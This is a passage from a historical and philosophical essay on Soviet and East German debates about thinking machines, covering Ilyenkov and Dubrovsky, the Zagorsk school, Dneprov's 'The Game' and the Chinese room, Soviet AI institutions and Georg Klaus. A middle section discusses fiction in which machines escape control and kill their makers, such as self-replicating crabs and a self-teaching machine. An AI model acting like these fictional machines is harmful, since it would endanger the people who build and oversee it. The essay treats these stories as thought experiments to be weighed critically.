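David Dubrovsky, Ilyenkov's most persistent Soviet critic, thought Ilyenkov had separated the mind too much from the brain. He opened the dispute in 1968 in *Voprosy filosofii*. In *To the 50th Anniversary of Debates with E.V. Ilyenkov*, Dubrovsky (2023) recalls objecting that Ilyenkov and Mikhailov dismissed the question of how mental states depend on brain processes as a "positivist" pseudo-problem, and that they denied that genes play any part in forming a personality.

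Dubrovsky's own answer to the first question was that a mental state is information, which a brain process carries in code. When someone sees an apple, a pattern of nervous activity carries information about the apple, much as ink carries a sentence. The experience is that information as it exists for the person. Information always needs a carrier, but different carriers can hold the same information. Explaining the mind therefore means deciphering the brain's code. He held that the "ideal", the philosophical term for thoughts and images as opposed to material things, exists only in the experience of individuals.

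Ilyenkov replied the same year, and again in *The problem of the ideal* (1979), which *Voprosy filosofii* printed after his suicide. He had written a longer version, *Dialectics of the Ideal*, in the mid-1970s, but the complete text did not appear until 2009. Maidansky (2010), in *Ascent toward the ideal*, treats the ideal as the central category in all of Ilyenkov's thinking. By "ideal" Ilyenkov meant a form that human activity gives to things, as when a potter shapes clay into a jar. The value of a banknote is a clearer case. Nobody can find it by analysing the paper or examining the owner's brain, because it consists in what a whole society does with such notes. A child meets prices, laws and rules of grammar as facts that the child cannot change by wishing.

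Dubrovsky and Ilyenkov were largely explaining different things. Dubrovsky wanted to know what happens in a person who understands a price, while Ilyenkov wanted to know how prices came to exist. Dubrovsky could say that all prices would vanish if all brains did, and Ilyenkov could reply that a brain that grew up outside society would contain no prices. Both would be right, because human thought needs both a brain and a society. But Ilyenkov was wrong to treat the brain's part as a false problem. A stroke can take away a person's ability to do arithmetic while leaving the culture and its numbers intact, and only a study of the brain can explain why.

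Dubrovsky's theory is more favourable to thinking machines than Ilyenkov's, even though Dubrovsky defended the brain's importance. If information can pass from one physical carrier to another, his theory does not limit experience to nerve cells. Glushkov, who thought a computer could record a person's consciousness, could have accepted most of this theory.

### The deaf-blind pupils of Zagorsk

Ilyenkov believed that work at a boarding school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, had settled the question of where the mind comes from. The psychologist Aleksandr Meshcheryakov helped to found the school in 1963, building on methods that Ivan Sokolyansky had developed since the 1920s. Meshcheryakov worked in the tradition of Aleksei Leontiev, a pupil of Vygotsky. Ilyenkov worked closely with Meshcheryakov and continued the work after Meshcheryakov died in 1974.

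Lessons began with ordinary objects. A teacher put a spoon in the child's hand, held the hand and guided it to the mouth. The teacher helped less as the child began to make the movement. The children learned to eat and dress in this way, and eventually to talk through a finger alphabet. They also learned shapes by moving through them. One girl walked through a ravine and then modelled it in plasticine, repeating with her hands the path she had walked.

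Four former pupils, Sergei Sirotkin, Natalya Korneeva, Aleksandr Suvorov and Yuri Lerner, graduated in psychology from Moscow University. In 1977 Ilyenkov drew his conclusions in *Kommunist*, the party's theoretical journal. He wrote that a deaf-blind child starts with only simple bodily needs and "no psyche at all", and that educators have to create one because it does not arise by itself. He took the four graduates as proof that educators could do this. When a student asked Suvorov how a mind could develop without sight and hearing if, as materialists hold, everything in the mind comes through the senses, Suvorov denied lacking either and said that he and his friends saw and heard "by the eyes of all our friends, all people, all humankind".

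Dubrovsky writes that he believed in the achievement, with some doubts, until one of the students' teachers sought him out and helped him see the records of the Institute of Defectology, which studied the education of disabled children. None of the four students had been deaf-blind from birth, and all had lost their sight and hearing late enough to have learned to speak. Lerner came to Zagorsk at 17, after three years at an ordinary school. Two still had some hearing and the other two some sight. Suvorov could cross Moscow alone by public transport.

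Dubrovsky, who calls Ilyenkov's account a falsification, is hardly neutral, but his case does not rest on his word alone. The criticisms appeared in a 1989 volume of conference papers, and its main report was by E. K. Shakenova and Sirotkin, who was one of the four. The institute's director endorsed their position. Dubrovsky's opponent Maidansky wrote in 2019 that the volume oozed "poison and scientific illiteracy", and accused the critics of lacking the power of abstraction that theory requires. That accusation does not answer the objection that a boy described as starting with no mind had already finished third grade.

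The school helped its pupils a great deal, and their success shows that touch and shared work can take over much of what sight and hearing usually do. But it does not show that society can make a mind from nothing. Even if all four pupils had been deaf-blind from birth, they would still have had human brains, so their progress could not have ruled out a contribution from genes and brains. It might have shown that a child needs other people to develop a human mind, which Dubrovsky had no reason to deny.

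The Zagorsk experiment does not count against thinking machines either. If Suvorov could share in the sights and sounds of all humankind, a being might understand much of the world through what others tell it. A defender of Ilyenkov would reply that the pupils handled spoons before they had words, but these four had learned words first.

### A route to machine reason

Since 2020, scholars have used Ilyenkov's argument to support opposite conclusions about AI. Chukhrov directs it against two philosophers of computation, Luciana Parisi and Reza Negarestani. Parisi holds that algorithms can now produce results their initial instructions did not contain, and regards this as a new, non-human kind of thought. Chukhrov replies that endless unforeseen output is only more data, and that human reason comes from dependence, because people are born helpless and die, and so have to think with and for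 one another. This is a good argument against treating novelty as thought, and Kolmogorov had similar contempt for the machine that recombined cowboy songs. But the fact that reason arose from need in our species does not show that it can arise in no other way.

Negarestani thinks that people can divide reason into functions and carry out each of them on a machine. Spivakov notices that he and Ilyenkov start from similar premises, since both believe that thought has a history instead of a fixed nature and lies largely outside the individual thinker's body. Negarestani concludes that human reason has always been artificial, because people made it, and that nothing prevents them from making it again in another material. Ilyenkov wanted to protect human uniqueness, but Spivakov finds in his writings a more demanding description of what a machine would have to do, not a mystical barrier. The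 machine would have to keep rebuilding its own way of thinking. On this reading, the machines at the end of "The Mystery of the Black Box" think for the first time when they decide together to destroy themselves, and the inventor's glimpse of reason is more than a joke.

This route is easier to imagine now than in 1966. A language model learns from writing that people produced for one another, so it starts with a large part of what Ilyenkov called the body of civilisation. An engineer who copied a single brain would have left all of that out. But a model trained on text learns from a record of other people's activity without taking part in it, and it needs none of the things the record describes. Giving it tools, a robot's body or a share in people's work would bring it closer to taking part. It is less clear what would give it needs, or whether thinking requires them.

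Ivashchuk (2025) considers needs essential to thinking. A learner becomes a thinker when a teacher's conflicting demands break the egoism natural to living creatures and implant unselfish needs. Human intelligence is therefore unnatural in this account, and AI is a "truncated projection" of it. The process turns destructive if the stronger side keeps all the power, and Ivashchuk thinks the Zagorsk teachers never found out how to prevent that. Anyone who wants such a monopoly of power over others could also use AI to get it.

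## Dneprov's stadium story and other fiction used as argument

Ilyenkov put part of his case against thinking machines into a satire, and other Soviet authors also argued through fiction. The clearest such argument is Dneprov's "The Game" (1961), a short story about a computer made of people. Anatoly Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich (1919–1975), a physicist and former military intelligence officer who later worked for *Tekhnika – molodezhi*, the magazine that printed Kolmogorov's lecture. "The Game" appeared in another popular magazine, *Znanie–sila* (Knowledge Is Power), about a month after Kolmogorov gave the lecture and several months before *Tekhnika – molodezhi* printed it.

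### A computer made of people

Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates of a congress of young mathematicians to spend a Sunday at the Lenin Stadium, playing what he calls a purely mathematical game. He arranges them in numbered teams on a grid. He gives binary numbers to the first player, who passes each one to a neighbour chosen according to how the number begins. Most of the others add their own number to whatever they receive, and the result determines whom they pass it to. The narrator sits between two teams, hears each number and passes on only its first four digits, so 111010 becomes 1110.

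By the third hour the narrator has dealt with at least seventy numbers, and everyone is hot and bored. A student from Saratov walks out, and soon afterwards Zarubin ends the game without saying who has won.

The next day the congress is due to discuss whether mathematical machines can think. Zarubin asks who knows what they did at the stadium, and nobody does. When he asks who knows Portuguese, the hall laughs. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells the delegates that they translated it into Russian: "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", but it came out garbled because somebody left early. The delegates had acted as the memory cells, adders, delay lines and switches of a Ural, a Soviet computer then in production. The Georgians held the program, the Ukrainians the rules of grammar and the Russians the dictionary.

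Zarubin concludes that machines do not think. His argument has four premises:

1. The people in the stadium did what a Ural does when it translates.
2. None of them understood the sentence, or even knew that they were translating.
3. The valves and magnetic cores of a real Ural understand even less than people do.
4. If no part of a system understands what the system is doing, the system does not understand it either.

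It follows that a Ural can translate a sentence without understanding it. Zarubin states the first three premises but only assumes the fourth, and the argument fails without it.

### Did the stadium understand Portuguese?

Anton Golovin, the congress's "cybernetics nut", immediately attacks the fourth premise. He objects that the players acted like single neurons, that nobody ever said a single neuron has thoughts, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Golovin is right that the premise proves too much. No nerve cell knows Portuguese, so Zarubin's reasoning would imply that Portuguese speakers don't understand it either.

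Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that the players could not conceive of. Golovin stops short and sits down. Dneprov lets Zarubin win the exchange by ridicule alone, though Golovin could have answered that a person's nerve cells are equally unaware of that person's thoughts, and nobody finds this absurd.

The fourth premise is also hard to reconcile with Zarubin's closing description of thinking as a higher form of motion of living matter. This description relies on the idea of a qualitative leap, in which a whole gains properties its parts lack, and Kolmogorov had just used the same idea to argue for thinking machines. The game also cannot show that thought requires living matter, because all 1,400 parts of this computer were alive.

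The stadium seems mindless partly because it is small and slow. If every player handled about 75 numbers, the whole game took roughly 100,000 steps. If each of the cortex's 10¹⁰ or so nerve cells fires once a second, reading the sentence for three seconds takes 3 × 10¹⁰ impulses. The players would need nearly 140 years without a break to pass that many numbers. This is a reason to distrust a conviction formed by picturing a single afternoon's game, though it does not show that a larger stadium would understand Portuguese.

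Dneprov does establish something more modest. When Zarubin reveals the translation, one delegate protests that nobody can carry out a task without understanding it. The game is a good counterexample, even though it never took place, because people can in principle carry out by hand any program that a computer can run. A correct translation therefore does not prove that whoever performed the steps understood the sentence. Golovin can still say that the stadium as a whole understood it, but he would have to explain why a system that understood the sentence let "ekkedt" pass. (This isn't decisive, because some people with damage to the brain's language areas also produce invented words without noticing.)

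### The Chinese room

Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), finds Dneprov's argument very similar to the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to work out which characters to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

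Philosophers were slow to notice the likeness. According to the English translation's editors, the Russian philosopher A. L. Dobrokhotov mentioned the story's plot in an interview but could not remember who wrote it. Egor Smirnov later recognised it as Dneprov's.

Zarubin tells his audience that, according to Turing, one has to become a machine to find out whether machines think. Turing described this requirement as the extreme form of an objection to his view, and he rejected it because it leads to solipsism. The game does not meet the requirement anyway, because each player acts as a switch or a memory cell rather than as the whole machine. Searle's version is stronger because one person does all the work.

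Searle came closer to answering Golovin's objection. Some critics argued, like Golovin, that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole room does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do every step in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

But this answer does not refute the reply. Someone who ran the program mentally would have separate abilities for answering in English and in Chinese. When Searle says in English that he understands no Chinese, he is reporting only on the first. This leaves open the original question of whether the second amounts to understanding. The case is also harder to imagine than it sounds, because a rule book good enough for open conversation would be far too long for anyone to learn.

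Searle and Zarubin also drew different conclusions about machines. Searle accepted that the brain is a machine and thought an artificial one could think if it had the brain's causal powers, but he denied that a program could supply them. Zarubin held that only living matter could think, though his game gave him no reason to believe this.

MDWiki's *Anatoly Dneprov (writer)* also compares the story with the "China brain", a thought experiment usually credited to the American philosopher Ned Block, who published it in 1978. In the usual version, each person in China does the work of one nerve cell and signals to others by radio. This case is harder to dismiss than the stadium because the people copy a brain, which does think, whereas Dneprov's players copied a computer, which many people already believed could not. Anyone who denies that the people of China form a mind has to explain what a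 brain has besides its pattern of signals.

### Machines that turn on their makers

Dneprov was a sceptic about machines, but three years before "The Game" he had also published two stories in which they get out of control. In one, "Suema" (short for the Russian for "self-improving electronic machine"), an engineer builds a machine that can see, hear, speak and read, and it teaches itself from books and conversation. Eventually it decides to find out how people work by dissecting its maker. It is only trying to learn, as he built it to do, and bears him no ill will.

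In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor named Cookling lands on an uninhabited island with a metal crab that can build copies of itself from the heaps of metal he has left there. The copies differ slightly, and when the metal runs short they begin taking one another apart. Cookling is delighted, because he wants the struggle to breed a weapon that will eat an enemy's tanks and guns. But the struggle favours the crabs that are best at getting metal, regardless of what he wants. A giant crab eventually kills Cookling for the metal in his teeth.

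Kolman later argued that a machine's aims always originate with its designer. Cookling gave the crabs their appetite for metal, but that does not help him. The story also raises a problem for Glushkov's hope of breeding a mind inside a computer by mutation and selection. Even if that worked, the resulting mind might not serve the programmer.

Neither story contradicts "The Game". Zarubin could insist that the crabs think no more than the stadium did, but they still kill Cookling. Together, the three stories suggest that a machine's danger depends on its actions and goals, and much less on whether it understands anything.

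But "Suema" and "Crabs on the Island" are weaker evidence than "The Game". A reader can check that the people passing numbers in "The Game" could run a translation program, whereas the crabs improve quickly instead of jamming or rusting only because Dneprov decided they would. Stories like these can answer someone who holds that a machine's aims could never harm the person who chose them, because they show a conceivable way it could happen, but they can't show that it is likely.

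Sobolev rejected such plots in "The Poetry of Mathematics", an article that *Literaturnaya gazeta* printed on 14 December 1961. He told readers not to heed the gloomy prophecies of "some foreign" science-fiction writers about thinking machines that would crush humanity. He said cybernetics would be people's friend, taking over rough work and freeing their minds for creative work. He gave no reason for thinking the prophecies wrong, and not all of them came from foreign writers.

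His forecasts about particular tasks were more careful. He expected machines to take over the simplest technical translations very soon and to produce decent word-for-word drafts. He thought they might also orchestrate music or arrange operas for the piano, but he saw no threat to lyric poets. By 1968 he was telling readers of *Pravda* that better machines would be able to solve astonishing problems, and even pose them.

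### The Strugatskys' four minutes

Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the most widely read Soviet science-fiction writers of the period, included an anecdote about a computer in their novel *Far Rainbow* (1963). Engineers in Massachusetts switch on a machine of almost unlimited capacity. After four minutes they turn it off, cut its power, cement up the entrances and surround the site with mines and barbed wire. The character who tells the story knows only that the machine had begun to "behave". One of its builders would say only that it had been frightening.

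The anecdote works well in the novel because the Strugatskys never reveal what the machine did. That also makes it hard to treat as an argument, since nobody can assess a danger without knowing what it is. The story does make one definite and rather hopeful assumption, that the builders recognised the danger within four minutes and that their switch still worked.

Elsewhere in the novel, thirteen scientists have joined themselves to machines to escape human emotion. Only one, Kamill, survives, and he is miserable because he can do everything but wants nothing. Although he is fictional, he shows that great ability and great ambition are at least separate ideas, while most frightening stories about machines assume that they come together.

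### Gansovsky on whether a machine can be a person

Sever Gansovsky, another science-fiction writer, contributed an essay, "The Machine as a Personality", to the 1968 collection edited by Berg and colleagues. He begins by asking whether dismantling a thinking machine will ever resemble murder if such machines become common. He reasons that we apply moral standards only to persons and to the societies they form, so he has to decide whether a machine can be a person.

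He answers that it cannot, because a person is the product of four "biographies": the evolution of the species, which provides a human body; the growth of that particular body; contact, through speech, with a culture thousands of years old; and a life of one's own in society. An engineer might build a machine as capable as the brain, but could not give it the last two biographies, which are social, by filling its memory.

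Gansovsky illustrates this with *War and Peace*. An engineer could store the novel in a machine, which would then "know" it in the sense that it could supply what follows any given line. But he argues that readers care about Natasha Rostova because they have lived through something like her dreams. To a reader with no such experience, even Lermontov's best verse would mean no more than an equation with three unknowns.

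Today's language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, and they can also discuss Natasha's motives, so he was wrong to assume that being able to continue a text rules out doing more with it. His claim about experience is harder to test. Readers follow characters whose lives are quite unlike their own, so they don't need to have had the same experiences, but they may still need some experience of wanting and losing things.

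Gansovsky then imagines wheeling the machine into a room where colleagues work, so that it hears and stores every conversation. He thinks it would still be an outsider. To take part in their life, it would have to enjoy fresh air, have a family, make friends, and love and hate. He says that how people think depends on what kind of arms, lungs and blood vessels they have. If someone grew a biological robot that resembled a human being in every respect, he would no longer call it a machine.

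This is a poor test for murder, because killing a newborn baby is murder even though the baby, which has a human body, has hardly begun a social biography. Gansovsky could reply that the baby will normally acquire one, but then he would have to explain why a machine that could acquire one does not count. He never considers whether a machine might suffer, though many people would think that more relevant to dismantling it than whether it has colleagues.

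Gansovsky also asks whether machines can surpass people in intelligence, and says it depends on what the word means. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had defined intelligence as the capacity to make a suitable choice based on information received. Gansovsky concedes that, by that definition, machines already far surpass people on many narrow problems. He prefers to define it as the ability to connect everything a person encounters, from elementary particles to Pushkin's poetry and a stranger's face in the street, to judge it by the interests of the society that formed that person, and to find ways of improving that society's life. By this definition, he argues, even the cleverest machine is less intelligent than the humblest person.

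But it would lose however well it made the connections, partly because no society had formed it. Gansovsky's one exception was that a machine could become a person if it belonged to a stable, developed society of its own kind, but he called the prospect of people creating such a society "for the present quite hypothetical".

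## Soviet AI researchers who set the question aside

In 1986 Germogen Pospelov asked fellow members of the Academy of Sciences to set up a council to promote artificial intelligence, and told them that, in the literal sense of the words, it "does not exist and will not exist". Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control, had led the campaign for Soviet AI research since the early 1970s. Kirtchik treats his statement as typical of the view that had won in Soviet institutions by then, which was that a computer is an instrument for thinking with and that researchers should ask what it can help people control.

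Pospelov had explained his reasoning a year earlier, writing that a computer can produce the same results as human creative work, but only because people have put their knowledge into it. When two computers play chess, he argued, the real contest is between the programmers. The example is a poor one because, as Glushkov had pointed out, a program can outdo its programmers. Kolman and Ilyenkov had argued at length that machines do not think. Pospelov took their conclusion as a working assumption, but he still aimed for machines that could produce the results of creative work. He conceded a lot by accepting that this was possible, because by Kolmogorov's functional definition a machine that produced all those results would be thinking.

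### Councils, and a conference in Tbilisi

AI became an official label in 1973, when the Academy created a Scientific Council on AI within its Committee on Systems Analysis. A year later the Council on Cybernetics gained an AI section. Pospelov headed both bodies, and many members, including Glushkov and the Novosibirsk computer scientist Andrei Ershov, belonged to both. The section ran a regular seminar in Moscow and made possible the first Soviet congress on AI, in Tbilisi in 1974.

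In September 1975 the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence met in the same city. It drew 220 scientists from abroad, more than a hundred of them American. Patrick Winston of MIT chaired the international committee, whose members included Berg and two founders of American AI, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. One Soviet participant reported that the American work was very specific, utilitarian and without theoretical justification, "but effective". Leading Soviet specialists thought their theory was at least as good, but saw that they were behind in money, training and equipment. Exchanges continued for a few years. In 1977 a Soviet group toured MIT, Stanford, Xerox and IBM, and Pospelov and the British researcher Donald Michie organised a meeting near Leningrad. Cooperation slowed after the invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

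The field was small. In 1975 the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 people who could lead an AI project. By 1986 Pospelov put the number working in AI at 250, when the United States probably had several thousand. Kirtchik pointed out in an interview that tens of thousands of Soviet specialists, by contrast, worked in economic cybernetics and industrial automation.

After Pospelov's 1986 report, the Academy decided to turn the AI section into the council he had wanted. The Council for Artificial Intelligence was established in 1987, separate from cybernetics. The Academy also recommended reopening the departments of computational linguistics that had closed in Moscow, Kiev, Novosibirsk and elsewhere. A Soviet Association for AI was founded in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

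### An economy to control

The planned economy was the largest system anyone hoped to control. From the 1960s Glushkov promoted OGAS, a national computer network that would collect economic information and help manage production. Kitov had lost his post after proposing something similar in 1959. Another academician, Nikita Moiseyev, wrote of an "economic autopilot". The state never built OGAS as Glushkov designed it. Instead, in the 1970s, Soviet industry installed many separate computerised management systems. In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov piloted his Granite project, which was meant to join these systems into one network. Unlike the earlier schemes, it would work with written descriptions of a plant or an oil field as well as figures.

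Gerovitch gives a reason to doubt that any such network could have worked as intended. Lower officials distorted their reports to make things look better than they were, so the centre filled up with false information, while people traded accurate information locally, like black-market goods. Computers amplified this fault. A cleverer machine at the centre would have worked from the same false reports, so this objection applies whether or not machines can think.

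### Situational management, step by step

The main Soviet research programme in AI came from the mathematician Dmitry Pospelov (1932–2019), who shared a surname with Germogen Pospelov. From 1964 to 1970 he and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin ran a seminar in Moscow on what engineers could learn from human thinking. They objected to the General Problem Solver, a program by the Americans Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that treated a problem as a maze and chose the best available path at each junction. They argued that real problems seldom come with a list of options. Pushkin had studied railway dispatchers, who have to work out what they could do about a blocked line before they can compare options. In *Thinking and Automata* (1972), he and Pospelov described a machine that would first model its surroundings and then construct the maze itself. They called it a *giromat*, a word from one of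 Lem's novels.

A second influence came from winter schools held at Komarovo, near Leningrad, between 1961 and 1970, where participants discussed the learning automata of the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin. A simple automaton has two possible actions and keeps a score for the one it is using. A reward raises the score, a penalty lowers it, and when the score runs out the automaton switches to the other action. Tsetlin and his colleagues found that many such devices could coordinate through local signals, with nobody directing them. Dmitry Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky explained this to general readers in *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor* (1984).

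Situational management was Pospelov's method for running large systems such as a seaport or a city. Each of these is unique, nobody can state its purpose exactly enough to calculate the best way of running it, and some of its parts are people with wills of their own. Such a system also has too many states to list. If a port has ten ships, and each can be in one of four places, carry one of five cargoes and have one of three degrees of urgency, there are 60 possibilities per ship and 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, for the port. A human dispatcher copes by recognising a few kinds of situation, and Pospelov wanted a controller to do the same.

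If a ship carrying fruit has waited nineteen hours at this port, and the ship at the nearest berth has 40 of its 1,000 tonnes left to unload, a simple controller would first turn these figures into words, using ranges from experienced dispatchers. Nineteen hours counts as "long" and 40 tonnes as "almost unloaded". The controller would then have a description close to ordinary language, such as "a ship with perishable cargo has waited long, and the ship at the nearest berth is almost unloaded". Finally, it would find the class that fits this description and apply that class's rule.

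| Class of situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Perishable cargo, nearest berth free | Bring the ship in |
| Perishable cargo, long wait, ship at nearest berth almost unloaded | Send a second crane to that berth |
| Durable cargo, short wait | Leave the ship at anchor |
| Anything else | Ask the dispatcher |

The second rule applies, so the controller sends the crane. Once the berth is empty, it describes the port again, finds that the situation now belongs to the first class, and brings the fruit in, without ever calculating the best possible timetable. It would have done the same after a wait of eighteen hours or with 50 tonnes left, which is how a few rules can cover an enormous number of states.

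Reasoning with such words requires care. If one ship is very close to a second, and the second is very close to a third, a person concludes that the first is fairly close to the third. A program that concluded "very close" every time would place the first ship in a row of a hundred very close to the last. Pospelov therefore developed what he called pseudo-physical logics, which represent people's rough everyday knowledge of distance, size, time and cause. He worked in dialogue with Lotfi Zadeh, the American inventor of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Later he also borrowed from Vladimir Propp's analysis of fairy tales, because a controller that deals with people has to describe typical characters and courses of action.

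A dispatcher can read these rules and object to one of them, which is an advantage over a long calculation. The port authority can also judge the controller by how long ships wait, without asking whether it thinks. But people still choose the classes, the ranges and the priority of fruit over machinery, so the controller only selects from options that people have defined. This falls well short of the giromat, which was supposed to define the options itself. In 1969 Pospelov said that a machine could become better at creative problems only if it contained a system of signs representing the outside world. He did not say how a machine would acquire one without people describing that world by hand. *Application of semiotic models* (Kulinich, 2022) describes a recent version of the method that relies partly on statistics, in which decision software extracts general relations between concepts from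 a large body of texts.

Engineers tried the approach in management, industry and medical diagnosis. But Kirtchik found the Soviet programme far more speculative overall than American AI and less tied to industrial use.

### Two ways to play chess

The strongest Soviet chess program, Kaissa, did not count as AI. Mikhail Donskoy's group developed it at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, and in 1974 it won the first world championship for computers. It played by searching through possible moves. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, final positions. A program can skip most of them. If it finds an opponent's reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies to that move. With the moves in the best order, this reduces the number of final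 positions to about 2,450 without changing the result.

Members of the AI councils often classed chess programs, along with programs that composed music, as operations research. They considered the chess program Kaissa an exercise in combinatorics because it examined thousands of positions, which a human master does not do.

The former world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer by training, tried to build a program that would look at only the few moves that mattered. In the 1960s he described a master's thinking as a control system with three levels: the path of one piece towards a target, the group of pieces that help or hinder it, and the whole board. He based the program, called Pioneer, on this model and worked on it with a team of mathematicians and government support until a few years before his death in 1995, but it never became a competitive player. In 1979 he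 proposed using its method to plan repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy for 15 and 25 years ahead.

Botvinnik may have described his own thinking wrongly, or left out the most important part. Masters recognise good moves quickly and often cannot say how. Either way, the contrast supports Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky, who had expected thinking machines to resemble brains about as closely as aircraft resemble birds.

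The councils had in effect defined AI by how a program works rather than by what it can do, and their definition left out the people who studied learning from examples. Mark Aizerman's group, whose machine had learned to read handwritten digits, did not belong to the AI bodies. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose theory of statistical learning later made them famous abroad, did not belong either. Today's language models learn statistically from enormous numbers of examples, so excluding this research was a serious mistake.

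Soviet researchers had not quite set aside the question of whether a machine can think. In *The Dynamics of Research Programs in the Artificial Intelligence Field*, a Moscow dissertation mostly about American research, Gerovitch (1991) argued that the dispute over this question largely determined which terms, problems, methods and standards researchers chose. The Soviet councils fit this argument well. They declined to call any machine a thinker, but they relied on their idea of how people think to decide which programs to call AI.

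### Kirtchik and Gerovitch on the reasons

Historians disagree about why Soviet AI took this form. In *Artificial Intelligence With a National Face* (2011), Gerovitch argues that American and Soviet specialists both looked for universal mechanisms of thought, but generalised from the ways of organising and making decisions they saw around them. In Kirtchik's summary, he holds that Americans pictured thinking as free choice among options, while Russian culture valued creativity highly but had little respect for freedom of choice.

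Kirtchik replies that Soviet authors contrasted creativity with mechanism, not with choice. She attributes the outcome to Marxism's influence, the field's roots in control theory, and the state's trouble coordinating its economy. In her interview, she adds that because there was no free market, coordination was a central problem for mathematicians and engineers.

At least one text gives Gerovitch good support. When Pushkin and Pospelov attacked the maze model, they complained that it reduced thinking to choosing among given options. But a national way of picturing thought should also have influenced Donskoy's group, Aizerman and Vapnik, who were Soviet too. Kirtchik can more easily explain why they differed from the Pospelovs, because her account concerns one group that had to distinguish itself from rivals with similar aims. She notes that presenting AI as a means of controlling large systems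 also helped make it politically acceptable.

Marxism explains this caution less than she suggests, since Glushkov, who sat on the same councils, argued in Marxist terms that computers could in principle do any intellectual work. Censorship doesn't seem to have forced the cautious answer either. The CIA concluded that dialectical materialism was not inhibiting Soviet AI research, and called the published discussions a rare example of intellectual freedom in the USSR.

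Economic need, too, is only a partial explanation. Emmanuil Braverman, a pioneer of machine learning, also designed models for controlling the Soviet economy, and Kirtchik was struck by how much mathematics the two subjects shared. So an interest in control gave nobody a reason to keep statistical learning out of AI. It does help explain the change after 1987, when reformers began to expect the market to coordinate the economy and AI specialists then moved from control systems towards "intelligent systems", a general information technology that did not depend on an economic plan.

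## Georg Klaus and the East German debate

In East Germany, the philosopher Georg Klaus (1912–1974) did more than anyone to make thinking machines a respectable subject. He argued that cybernetics confirmed dialectical materialism and described in several books how a machine might form a model of its surroundings and learn from its mistakes.

Klaus, a railwayman's son from Nuremberg, had studied mathematics for three semesters when the Nazis arrested him for his work in the Communist Party. According to Segal's *Kybernetik in der DDR* (Cybernetics in the GDR, 2001), he kept his sanity in Dachau by playing chess without a board. After the war he took a doctorate at Jena with a thesis on isomorphism, in which two different systems share the same pattern of relations. In 1953 he became professor of logic in Berlin. He knew no Russian but read English fluently, so he could study Ashby in the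 original.

Klaus introduced cybernetics carefully to the ruling Socialist Unity Party. In 1955 he had Kolman's defence of the subject printed in the magazine *Forum*, and in 1957 he gave a lecture of his own, "Electronic Brain against Human Brain?" His 1958 article for *Einheit*, the party's theoretical journal, discusses Marx and the Soviet Union for seven pages before the word "cybernetics" appears. Klaus compared computers by their speed, listing 250 multiplications a second for the American ENIAC, 3,000 for Stockholm's BESK and 8,000 for Moscow's BESM. He added that there would have been no Sputnik without computers.

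Klaus's main book on the subject, *Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* (Cybernetics from a Philosophical Viewpoint), appeared in 1961. In it he paired cybernetic ideas with Marxist ones, matching the control loop to the dialectical unity of opposites and feedback to the way an effect acts back on its cause. These pairings gave party readers a familiar vocabulary, but they prove little about machines. The feedback between a thermostat and a room, for example, is no reason to believe that the thermostat thinks.

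Klaus did not think Marxists could settle such questions with quotations. In 1964 he wrote that the Marxist classics were not Church Fathers and had said nothing about cybernetics, mathematical logic or quantum physics. *»Die marxistischen Klassiker sind keine Kirchenväter«* (Franz 2013), an essay by a former student, takes its title from this remark.

### Information as a property of properties

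Wiener had written that information is neither matter nor energy, and that no materialism could survive without admitting this. One East German philosopher remembered the sentence as a thorn in the flesh. Accepting information as a third kind of thing meant that materialism was false, but denying that it existed left cybernetics with nothing to study.

Baker (2011), in *Red Helmsman*, a study of East German cybernetics, explains how Klaus resolved this problem. Klaus held that information is a property of properties, rather than an object or a property of an object. For example, the groove of a gramophone record has a shape, which is a property of the plastic. That shape varies in a certain order, and the order is the information. Information cannot exist without some material thing, so there is no third realm.

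Like Dubrovsky's theory, this helps the case for thinking machines, because the same order can occur in a groove, a magnetic tape or a nerve.

### The machine's inner model

Klaus took his most useful idea from the West German engineer Karl Steinbuch. Steinbuch said that a system has a "model structure" if it tries out possible actions on an internal model of the outside world and then carries out only the one that gives the desired result in the model. The system learns by using its successes and failures to improve the model.

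A prisoner playing chess without a board uses a mental model of the game. The player pictures the position, tries a bishop move, sees that it loses a rook, and tries something else before announcing a move. Klaus thought that human brains construct such models, that other organisms have them, and that automata could have them too.

Klaus distinguished two stages in the development of these automata. At the earlier stage, the designer fixes the model permanently, so the machine can take in only what its structure allows. He compared this to apriorism, the doctrine that the mind brings its basic forms of knowledge to experience instead of learning them from it. At the later stage, the machine changes its model depending on whether its actions succeed or fail.

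Suppose a machine steers a cart and its model predicts that the cart will stop 20 centimetres after braking, but on a polished floor it takes 30. If the model is fixed, the cart will overshoot every time, but if the machine corrects its estimate by half the error after each attempt, it will predict 25 centimetres, then 27.5, then 28.75. The cart will soon stop about where it should, even if the machine's designer has never seen the floor.

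It is less clear how this fits Lenin's theory of reflection. Lenin held that knowledge is an image of reality, and Klaus tried to save this idea by treating the image as something people construct out of signs. Franz considers the inner model a separate approach that would have let Klaus give up the idea altogether, though Klaus left open whether to do so. The two approaches differ because an image is judged by how well it resembles its object, and a model like the cart's by whether its predictions come true. But Marxists had always regarded practice as the test of knowledge, so Klaus could defend the inner model as orthodox even if it did not fit Lenin's wording.

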